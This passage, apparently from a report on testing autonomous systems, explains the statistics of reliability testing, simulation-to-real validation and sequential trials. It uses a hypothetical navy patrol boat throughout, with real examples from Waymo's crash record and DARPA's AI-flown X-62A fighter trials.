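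In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

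That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at human drivers' death rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure calculation for injuries requires only about 3.9 million miles.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just under RAND's 275 million, which applies only to a record with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

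For more frequent events, the record is strong evidence. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its figures imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers, and three serious crashes, compared with 58. Three is a small count, but by the same 95% standard the long-run average could be at most about eight, still far below 58.

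The 82% reduction depends partly on how Waymo built the human benchmark. People do not report all injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo did not make this adjustment for serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method, which matched human and driverless vehicles by vehicle type, road type and location.

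The comparison also pools miles from many software releases. Pooling them gives Waymo enough data to detect a difference, but the result describes the fleet's past performance better than the current version's.

The average hides large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

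In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. From 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous cars on California freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The department's spokesperson said restrictions and corrective actions had already followed similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway operations across the country, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

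None of this contradicts the 82%, because a car that drives into a closed lane adds to the count of injury crashes only if somebody gets hurt. The patrol boat's collision rate could also hide a rare fault, as average accuracy can. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a vessel under tow, and the boat hits the tow cable every time but never collides in any other encounter. Its overall collision probability is then 1 in 10,000 per encounter, and it would have a 74% chance of passing the navy's 2,995-encounter test.

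### Using what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound does not use what engineers knew before the trial, such as results from simulation or from earlier boats. Bayesian inference does. Engineers first state how probable they consider each possible collision rate (the prior), then use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities with the trial results. However, few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and the answer may depend heavily on the prior they choose.

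Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the position that claims about safety are rarely certain. They consider an expert who makes a single claim and states how confident they are in it. Analysts then assume the worst about everything the expert left open.

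Suppose the navy's engineers are 99% confident that the probability of a collision per encounter is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with that, there is a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance that the boat collides at every encounter. The expected collision probability is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Even a short trial removes most of this risk, because a boat that always collides would fail at its first encounter. After 100 encounters without a collision, the worst-case expected probability falls to about 1.4 in 10,000.

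Analysts can use the same approach to calculate how confident the navy should be that the boat meets its requirement. Let θ be the engineers' prior confidence that the collision probability is at most ε, and let *L* be the required limit. In the worst case, all the remaining probability lies just above *L*, because among boats that miss the requirement, those have the best chance of a clean record. After *n* clean encounters, the confidence that the boat meets the limit is at least

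θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

For ε = 1 in 10,000 and L = 1 in 1,000, the navy needs this many clean encounters to reach 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Engineers who have good grounds to be 90% confident before the trial that the boat meets the limit could cut the trial by more than two-thirds. Those who start at 50% need slightly more encounters than the zero-failure bound requires, but they get a probability that this particular boat meets the limit, which the bound does not provide.

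The method makes all the assumptions of the zero-failure bound. It also assumes that real evidence supports the prior confidence and that analysts do not count that evidence again in the trial. New designs seldom have such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten support 92% confidence. That would be enough for the patrol boat only if the navy had already built ten similar boats and shown that each met the 1-in-10,000 mark.

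When the reliability requirement is extreme, a failure-free trial adds very little to the prior belief that the system meets it. In another of their examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. To conclude from a failure-free test that the system meets this requirement, they essentially have to believe that it does before the test begins.

### Measuring improvement during development

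So far the boat has stayed the same throughout its trials, but during development it is supposed to change. Testers find faults, engineers fix them, and failures become rarer. Engineers call this reliability growth. They often describe it with the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by test hour *t*, and λ sets the scale. Failures arrive at a steady rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

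Suppose the patrol boat has had 20 failures by hour 100 and 40 by hour 400. These are mostly late turns and lost radar tracks, which are far more common than collisions. While the test time quadrupled, the number of failures doubled:

40/20 = (400/100)^β, so 2 = 4^β and β = 0.5

λ = 20/100^0.5 = 2

The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). At hour 400 it is 2 × 0.5 × 400^(−0.5) = 0.05 failures per hour, so the current mean time between failures is 20 hours. Dividing all the hours by all the failures gives a cumulative mean of 400/40 = 10 hours. This figure understates the boat's current reliability because it includes failures caused by faults that engineers have since fixed.

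This illustration uses only two points, but in practice analysts fit the curve to the time of every failure. Even with 40 failures, the estimate of β would have a margin of error of about ±0.15. Because of that error alone, the current mean time between failures could be anywhere from about 15 to 29 hours.

Further improvement takes longer and longer. On this curve, the mean time between failures in hours is the square root of the total number of test hours. To double it from 20 hours to 40, the navy would need 1,600 test hours in all, and to reach 100 hours it would need 10,000.

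Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The faults that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

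Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a curve to the aviation requirement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

### When an update breaks the curve

A growth curve extrapolates from past fixes, so its forecasts depend on later changes having similar effects. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Other fixes do not work. California's account of the freeway incidents suggests that Waymo's corrective actions in May were not enough.

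Retraining the patrol boat's camera software is usually a larger change than a patch to hand-written code, because it can alter the result for any image. The boat may begin to miss vessels it used to detect, and the old failure times are then a poor guide to new ones.

Testers can check for a break of this kind by counting failures after an update. The original curve predicts about two failures between hours 400 and 440. If an update at hour 400 made no difference, six or more failures in that period would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to start a new curve. A period with no failures is much weaker evidence of a break, since it would occur 14% of the time even if the update had made no difference.

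Changes in test conditions can also distort the curve. If testers move the boat from open water to a crowded harbour, it will probably fail more often even though nobody has changed it. If they move it from the harbour to open water, its reliability may appear to grow when it has not.

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense proposes growth curves for autonomous systems. Testers would plot losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, as well as major and minor failures. They would use the trends to estimate when a system will reach a suitable level of performance, and to identify systems that are lagging and need more work. The guidebook leaves the choice of statistical model to the testers, but warns that most models do not account for changes in the environment and that some simple ones may not suit complex systems.

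Counting incorrect decisions gives testers far more data than counting accidents. After 400 hours without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the patrol boat's collision rate is still one per 133 hours, while 40 late turns and lost tracks are enough to show a trend. But reviewers have to judge which turns were late, and if they become stricter halfway through the programme, the curve will bend upwards although the boat is no worse. Testers therefore need a written standard, and should rescore the old recordings whenever they revise it. They also need separate evidence that fewer late turns mean fewer collisions, because an update might eliminate hundreds of harmless late turns near ferries and leave the boat just as likely to steer between a tug and its barge.

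## Iterative testing: using many cheap trials to choose a few accurate ones

The navy can test about ten encounters in a day of sea trials. A computer could simulate a hundred thousand in that time, but its waves, radar echoes and rudder are approximations, and some of them will be wrong. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between the two. Testers first run cheap simulations to find out which conditions are worth testing more accurately at sea, then use the sea trial results to check the simulations.

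### One turn of the cycle

The cycle starts with a single component, because the whole boat can meet the world in far too many ways to test at once. For the patrol boat's course planner, it might go like this:

1. Testers simulate 1,000 encounters in each of 1,000 conditions and count how often the planner turns late.
2. In 700 conditions the planner almost never turns late, and in 200 it almost always does. The testers set these 900 aside because they already know the outcome.
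3. They pick 20 of the remaining 100 conditions and sail each one ten times. Transponders on the other vessels send the planner exact positions, so camera and radar errors play no part.
4. They compare the results. At one closing speed, the simulator predicted late turns in half the runs, but at sea the boat turns late in nine out of ten. If the simulator were right, nine or more late turns would occur only about 1% of the time. With 20 conditions to compare, one such surprise could still be chance, so the testers sail this condition again and get much the same result.
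5. Engineers find that the simulated boat turns as quickly as one with empty tanks. They correct the model and rerun the whole batch, because the faulty results determined which conditions the testers discarded.
6. Once simulator and sea trials agree, the testers add the camera and tracking software, or rougher water, and start again.

A mismatch usually means that the cheap model or its assumptions are wrong, according to the Department of Defense. It can also come from the live trial, for example if the crew ran the target vessel too fast, so testers need to check both before they change the model.

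### Why some trials teach more than others

Let *p* be the probability that the boat turns late in a given condition. If testers score each trial as 1 for a late turn and 0 otherwise, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.25, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.01.

A high variance means that a trial's outcome is hard to predict, but an unpredictable outcome isn't always informative, as a coin toss shows. Suppose, as is common, that the chance p of a late turn rises with closing speed along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the testers want to know the speed at which p reaches 50%. The information that each trial gives about that speed is then proportional to the variance, p(1 − p). Ten runs near that speed give about as much information as 250 runs at a speed where the boat turns late 1% of the time.

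This applies to trials that testers score as pass or fail. If they also record the closest approach in metres, even a run that the boat was sure to pass could show that the simulator's prediction is off by 40 metres.

Trials near a limit, like a directed search, do not measure the overall collision rate, and most collisions may happen away from that limit. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy, with a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, and 1% are hard, with a probability of 1 in 20. About two-thirds of all collisions then happen in easy encounters. Testers who drop the easy conditions from their sea trials still need other evidence about rare failures in those conditions.

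### When the simulator discards the wrong conditions

If the simulator is inaccurate, testers may discard conditions they should have tried at sea. Suppose the patrol boat's simulator produces too little radar clutter. It will then show the boat passing wooden vessels safely in fog and choppy water, and the testers will leave that condition out of the sea trials. Comparing the simulator with the sea trials cannot expose the error, because the trials do not include the discarded conditions.

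Testers can reduce this risk by reserving some live trials for a random sample of the discarded conditions. If the boat fails in 10% of the conditions that the simulator rated safe, 20 random trials have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in only 1%, the chance drops to 18%. Random trials are therefore a good way to detect a simulator that is wrong in many conditions, but they can easily miss an error that affects only a few.

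The choice has to be random because testers who choose for themselves tend to pick conditions they already suspect. They should also draw a few trials from conditions the simulator rated hopeless. An error there is less dangerous, but it could lead the navy to keep the boat in port on days when it could have operated.

### From the bench to the sea

Between the fast simulator and the open sea are several intermediate kinds of test. Methods that can examine huge numbers of situations do so by simplifying them, and the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to repeat often. For the patrol boat, the Department of Defense's sequence would look roughly like this:

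| Stage | What it tests | What testers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | Tracking and planning software, in millions of encounters | Real physics, sensors and timing |
| Bench test | The same software on the boat's own computer, at normal speed | Volume, because a simulated hour takes an hour |
| Simulation with operators | How people ashore respond when the boat asks for help | More volume, because people need rest |
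| Live boat with simulated traffic | The real hull and rudder, in encounters too dangerous to stage | Real sensor data about the simulated vessels |
| Live trial on a closed range | The whole boat against real vessels that testers direct | Dangerous encounters and most combinations of conditions |
| Operational test | An ordinary unit's patrol in a realistic exercise | Control over conditions, and most repeats |

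The boat's four-second delay in image processing could go unnoticed in the first stage, where the simulator can wait for the software to finish before moving the other vessels. On the bench, the other vessels keep moving while the boat's computer works, so the delay appears.

The fourth stage is an example of live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment, people operating simulators and fully simulated participants. The Department of Defense advises programmes to start with mostly simulated participants and add real ones as the system matures. Testers could send the real patrol boat towards a simulated tug and barge, so no one would get hurt if it steered between them.

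Testers can also move towards the final hardware in steps by running the software on a surrogate, a vehicle that stands in for the final one. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to small uncrewed aircraft, a modified fighter and finally the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby plane can supply position and speed data for the software to act on. In June 2024, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced flights in which an AI agent directed an L-29 jet trainer against a virtual adversary, with eight test cases per flight. The agent gave heading, speed and altitude commands, so the flights tested its tactics more than its fine control of the aircraft.

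A surrogate can mislead if it handles differently from the vehicle it stands in for. If the navy first runs its planner on a nimble rubber dinghy, some turns that would start too late on the patrol boat will look fine.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In sequential testing, testers learn from earlier results within a single series of trials. They check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. According to Medlin, Ahrens and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study on Applying Sequential Analyses in Operational Testing*, the approach formally began in ballistics testing for the Department of Defense, which still underuses it.

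The classic method is the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the navy would accept a boat that turns late in 5% of encounters but not one that does so in 20%, and wants at most about a 5% chance of either kind of wrong decision. After each encounter, testers calculate

ratio = probability of the results so far if the rate is 20% / probability of the same results if the rate is 5%

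A late turn multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a timely one multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Testing continues until the ratio either reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), in which case the boat fails, or falls to 1/19, in which case it passes. The boat therefore fails if its first three turns are late and passes if its first 18 are timely.

A conventional test with the same 5% limits needs 50 encounters. The sequential test needs about 31 on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 23 if it is 20%. But if a boat's true rate is between those two, the test could run well past 50 encounters, so testers usually set a maximum.

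As with the zero-failure test, the testers have to choose the rule before they start. Suppose the navy compares two equally good versions of the software, checks the results after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% significance threshold. It will wrongly declare one version better about 14% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to about 19%, because a random difference could pass the threshold at any check. Wald's thresholds already account for checking after every trial.

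### Machine learning in an F-16

The US Air Force has used a similar cycle on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. From December 2022, machine-learning agents flew it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. These agents are flight-control programs, not language models.

The programme started with simulated dogfights, in which the agents beat human pilots five times out of five. But according to Defense News, developers had not yet trained those agents to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, a problem that counting simulator wins would not have revealed.

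Shield AI, one of the developers, describes its later process in *Autonomy for the World*. It tested its agents first in detailed simulations, then on real aircraft hardware, and only then in supervised flight. To be ready to fly, an agent had to score a kill in more than 90% of the matches it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, whose own agents used the same aircraft as DARPA's, reported twelve flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents flew a real jet against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron said the team had met no major problems but found some differences from the simulation results, which it had expected.

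Between flights, engineers used differences like these to change the agent itself, as well as to learn where the simulator fell short. In Shield AI's account, pilots noticed that the agent closed too aggressively when it lined up a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to range. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the agent's precision and safety improved in later tests.

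The Air Force Research Laboratory's team could update an agent and fly it again within hours because the aircraft did not depend on the agents for its safety. An older system on board monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Chief test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current that, as a result, every test had carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

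Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights for the DARPA programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming during three periods of testing. The flights therefore tested many versions of the software, so they cannot be counted as 21 trials of one system.

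In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The team increased the risk in steps by having the agents fly defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes. In those passes, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over.

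Officials declined to say how often the agents won. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Kendall was describing a DARPA briefing about combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and did not mention these flights, so his remark does not establish how often the agents won in them. DARPA's 2023 announcement also does not specify the differences from simulation or their size. Outsiders can tell that the team found and fixed mismatches, but not whether the simulator became more accurate over the ten months.

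### From dodging missiles to real sensors

A 2025 project called Have Remy followed the funnel from cheap tests to accurate ones more closely, but it filtered agents, while the guidebook's cycle filters conditions. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to evade missiles. The best moved from simple, randomised simulations to more detailed ones, and at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights against simulated missiles. In one flight, the agent turned left by rolling right and pushing the nose down, where a fighter pilot would have banked left and pulled back on the stick.

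The aim was to find out whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the real jet. Dodging every missile mattered less, since some scenarios made escape impossible. Those scenarios were still useful because engineers could compare the manoeuvre in flight with the one in simulation, even though they could learn nothing from the pass/fail result.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions and just over 100 live test points. The company concludes that the agents' skills transferred well to flight. It also recreated behaviour from the flights in simulation and could write and test corrections within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the agents were repeatedly flown and retrained or moved from simulation to flight only once.

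All of this work left out a large part of the problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A had no real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, agents used an infrared sensor to intercept live aircraft 27 times over eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. Even if no attempts failed, 27 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 10%, and only for similar targets.

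The work has also expanded from a single unusual aircraft to a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying the jet, with a pilot on board who can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these modified F-16s to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. The results may inform the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

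### How much does iteration save?

The Department of Defense acknowledges that its process is complex and takes a lot of time, people and equipment. It says the benefits are "likely to greatly offset these costs" because the process avoids late repairs and unnecessary full-system tests, but it gives no figures.

The programme had planned to fly its agents on smaller aircraft first. DARPA quotes Hefron, its programme manager, as estimating that going straight to the X-62A saved "a year or more". This is only an estimate, because nobody flew the smaller aircraft for comparison. The saving also came from skipping a step in the build-up, which the X-62A's safety system and pilots made acceptable, so it does not show that repeated cycles save time. The test pilot who wrote the 2025 paper still described assessing autonomy in high-performance aircraft as slow.

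In *Case Study on Applying Sequential Methods in Operational Testing*, Haman, Pagán-Rivera and colleagues (2022) say only that wider use of sequential testing may save money and time. The drop from 50 encounters to about 31 in the patrol boat example is calculated for one question and assumes that encounters are independent and the software doesn't change. Measuring directly what the full cycle saves would require a controlled comparison. The navy could plant known faults in the boat's software and give two test teams the same budget, with one following a fixed plan and the other iterating, then count the faults each team found.

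## When simulation results can count as evidence

So far, the navy has used its simulator mainly to choose sea trials. It would save much more time if it could also count simulated encounters as evidence of how often the boat will fail at sea. Suppose the boat fails in 2% of 100,000 simulated encounters, where a failure means passing within 50 metres of another vessel. The sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. The failure rate at sea could be very different.

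### Good enough for one use

In verification, engineers check that a simulation does what its designers specified. For the patrol boat, they might confirm that the code solves the drag equations correctly and that a turn to port remains a turn to port when one program passes it to another. The Department of Defense warns that common simulation platforms handle rotation differently, which complicates linking them to live equipment.

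In validation, engineers check whether the simulation is close enough to reality for its intended use. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation. The patrol boat simulator correctly calculated the turns of a boat with empty tanks, but the real boat's tanks were full.

Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for one stated use. The navy might accredit its simulator for measuring how closely the boat passes a single vessel in open water, given that vessel's exact position. That decision would not cover how well the camera detects vessels in fog, because nobody has compared the simulated fog with real fog.

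A simulator can be good enough for one question and not for another, even within the same waters. Suppose one planner fails in 8% of encounters at sea and another in 11%, and the simulator understates both rates by six percentage points. The navy would see 2% and 5%, so it would pick the better planner but badly underestimate its failure rate.

A simulator may be valid only for a narrow use. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm put toy kitchen items into a box and simulated the same attempts. Across four starting positions for the items, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, where 1 means the simulated score predicts the real one perfectly and 0 means it does not help. With the same robot, software and simulator, the correlation fell to about −0.05 when they left out one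 position. That position was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Simulated scores distinguished it from the easier positions but did not predict the smaller differences among those.

### What each kind of simulation can show

Faster-than-real-time simulation is good for finding faults in decision software and comparing versions, but it tells testers little about sensors or timing.

The Department of Defense says in the guidebook that this kind of simulation can examine autonomous software "over trillions of scenarios". At 1,000 times real time, a ten-minute encounter takes 0.6 seconds, so a trillion of them would take about 19,000 processor-years. With 10,000 processors, the navy would need almost two years, and would have to start again after each major software change. If each scenario lasted only ten seconds, the same processors would need about 12 days. The claim is therefore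 plausible for very short scenarios but not for whole encounters. The department also notes that some decision software can run only in real time, which would increase the total for a trillion ten-minute encounters to 19 million processor-years.

Actual test campaigns are much smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source program for driverless cars, on a simulation of a University of Michigan test track. They ran about 3,500 laps in 936 hours on several 36-core servers. At that pace, a trillion laps would take about 30 million years.

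The bench test of the patrol boat's own computer is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which engineers connect real equipment to a simulation that runs in real time. If they also connect the steering gear, they can measure how quickly the rudder responds. They learn nothing new about the parts they still simulate, such as the waves and the radar echoes.

Live, virtual and constructive testing adds people and moving vehicles. Liu and colleagues also drove a real car with Autoware around the physical track, among simulated traffic. The car and the simulated vehicles reacted to each other. In one run, a simulated vehicle ran a red light, and the car braked but still "hit" it, without harm to anyone.

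Testers can add simulated vehicles to the camera images or send the vehicles' positions straight to the planning software. The researchers in this test sent positions, so their results cover the planner's decisions and the real car's movement, but not whether its cameras would have detected the other vehicles.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

The simplest way to validate the patrol boat's simulator, comparing its average closest approach with the average at sea, can miss a dangerous error. Suppose both averages are 200 metres, but the standard deviation is 20 metres in the simulator and 60 metres at sea. If both sets of distances follow a normal distribution, the boat passes within 100 metres of another vessel in about one in 3.5 million simulated encounters, but in about one in 21 at sea. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to compare variability as well as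 the mean.

It also suggests building a fast surrogate model for each part of a slow simulator and linking the surrogates. This adds a second possible source of error. If a surrogate model reproduces the patrol boat's simulator to within a metre, and the simulator is 40 metres too optimistic, the surrogate will be about 40 metres too optimistic. Engineers therefore have to compare the simulator with the boat's actual performance at sea, as well as checking that the surrogate matches the simulator.

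Even when the average and spread match, the simulator may be wrong about individual encounters. It might overstate the boat's performance in fog and understate it in rain, with the errors cancelling out. Testers can detect this with paired trials, in which they run an encounter at sea, recreate it in the simulator with the same vessels, speeds and weather, and compare the outcomes.

### Correcting the 2%

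Suppose the navy chooses 50 encounters at random from the same range as the 100,000 simulated ones and runs them at sea. The boat fails in four. In simulations of the same 50 encounters, it fails in one of those four and in none of the other 46.

If the testers simply pooled all the results, they would count 2,004 failures in 100,050 encounters and still report 2%. The simulated runs would swamp the sea trials. Instead, they can use the pairs to estimate the simulator's error and add it to the simulated rate:

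corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (live result − paired simulated result)

= 2% + (4 − 1)/50 = 8%

Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The difference is 1 in three pairs and 0 in the other 47, so its variance is about 0.056. The standard error is √(0.056/50), or about 3.4 percentage points. By a rough normal approximation, the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.6 points.

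More simulation does not reduce this margin. If the navy ran ten million simulated encounters, the error from simulation would almost disappear, but there would still be only 50 pairs. The navy would need about 200 pairs to halve the margin.

The simulator helps a little. The 50 sea trials alone also give an estimate of 8%, with a margin of about 7.5 points. The navy would need about 65 sea trials to reach a margin of 6.6 points without simulation, so the simulator saves about 15 trials.

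With so few failures, the normal approximation is unreliable. It gives a range of about 1.4% to 14.6%, which includes the simulator's 2%. An exact calculation from the sea trials alone gives about 2.2% to 19%. If the true rate were 2%, four or more failures in 50 encounters would occur less than 2% of the time. The simulator therefore probably underestimates the failure rate, though the navy does not yet know by how much.

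Testers need to choose the encounters at random. If they added the simulator's average error in trials near the boat's limits to its overall rate, the result would be wrong. They can include such trials only if they know the probability of choosing each one and weight the results accordingly.

### How well simulators predict real tests

This correction is an example of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a closely related method and derived how much simulation can help:

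variance of the estimate = (1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × variance of one live result

Here *n* is the number of paired trials, *k* is the number of extra simulations, and ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results. As *k* grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 − ρ². For the patrol boat, ρ is about 0.48, so unlimited simulation can cut the variance by only about 23%. With a correlation of 0.9, it could cut the variance by 81%, making 50 paired trials as useful as about 260 ordinary ones.

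A constant bias in a simulator does less damage than an error that varies unpredictably from one encounter to the next, even if the varying error averages to zero. If a simulator put every closest approach exactly 40 metres too far away, its results would still correlate perfectly with the sea trials, and testers who knew about the bias could subtract it.

Correlations measured on real machines vary widely:

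| Real test | Source | Correlation with simulation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car: distance to nearest vehicle and to lane centre | Luo and colleagues | Above 0.9 | About 70–83% less variance |
| Robot arm picking up varied objects | Badithela and colleagues | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer live trials |
| Robot arm, four starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer live trials |
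| Four-legged robot following speed commands | Luo and colleagues | 0.07 | Less than 1% less variance |
| Robot arm, three starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | About −0.05 | None |

The best result came from driving through intersections, where 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated one, estimated the distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives alone. But the simulator reconstructed scenes from recordings of those same drives, so it would probably predict less well in places where nobody had driven.

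For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6% because they could not reuse the model's training pairs to compute it.

All these figures concern averages, such as mean distance or mean score. A simulator that predicts a car's usual distance from other vehicles may still be poor at predicting its rare collisions. Comparable figures for aircraft are scarce. DARPA found that the X-62A flights differed from simulation but did not say by how much.

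### Combining several levels of accuracy

The navy also has evidence from bench tests, operators in simulators and earlier versions of the boat. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue that testers should treat such results as one body of evidence. They want developers to give the government summaries of their tests and to record how accurate each model is. In their example, software looks for people and vehicles in drone video, which they blurred to create lower levels of accuracy. A map of the errors showed that the software did worst near the edges of the image. They call for methods to combine the results but do not supply one. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report from the Acquisition Innovation Research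 Center, describes work on Bayesian methods for combining results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests.

One way to combine levels is to correct each one with the next more accurate one. Suppose the navy takes 2,000 of its simulated encounters and repeats them on a bench with the boat's own computer. At ten minutes each, this takes about two weeks of continuous running. The bench reveals the slow image processing, and the boat fails in 60 more encounters than in the fast simulator, or 3% of the total. The testers also repeat the 50 live encounters on the bench. This time the boat fails in three of the four encounters it failed at sea, and in no others. The estimate is then

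2% + 60/2,000 + (4 − 3)/50 = 7%

If the fast simulator's failures all recur on the bench, the margin is about 4 points instead of 6.6. Bench results match sea results more often than the fast simulator's do, so the live trials have less error to correct. The normal approximation is even rougher here, because bench and sea results differed only once.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation results to estimate real performance without recreating every live trial in the simulator, which is often impractical. It trains a model to predict real results from simulations not matched to live trials, older software versions and other vehicles, then uses trials of the current system to correct the model's average error. In tests on driving and robot arms, this cut the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%. The method could help a navy that installs new software every week, because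 encounters recorded with earlier versions would still improve the prediction, even though they could not count as trials of the new one.

Engineers can also assume a maximum error for the simulator. If they are sure that it understates the patrol boat's failure rate by at most three percentage points, they can turn a simulated rate of 2% into an upper limit of about 5%. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) points out that the result is valid only if the assumption is correct. If the boat's true failure rate is 8%, the 5% limit is wrong however many simulations the navy runs.

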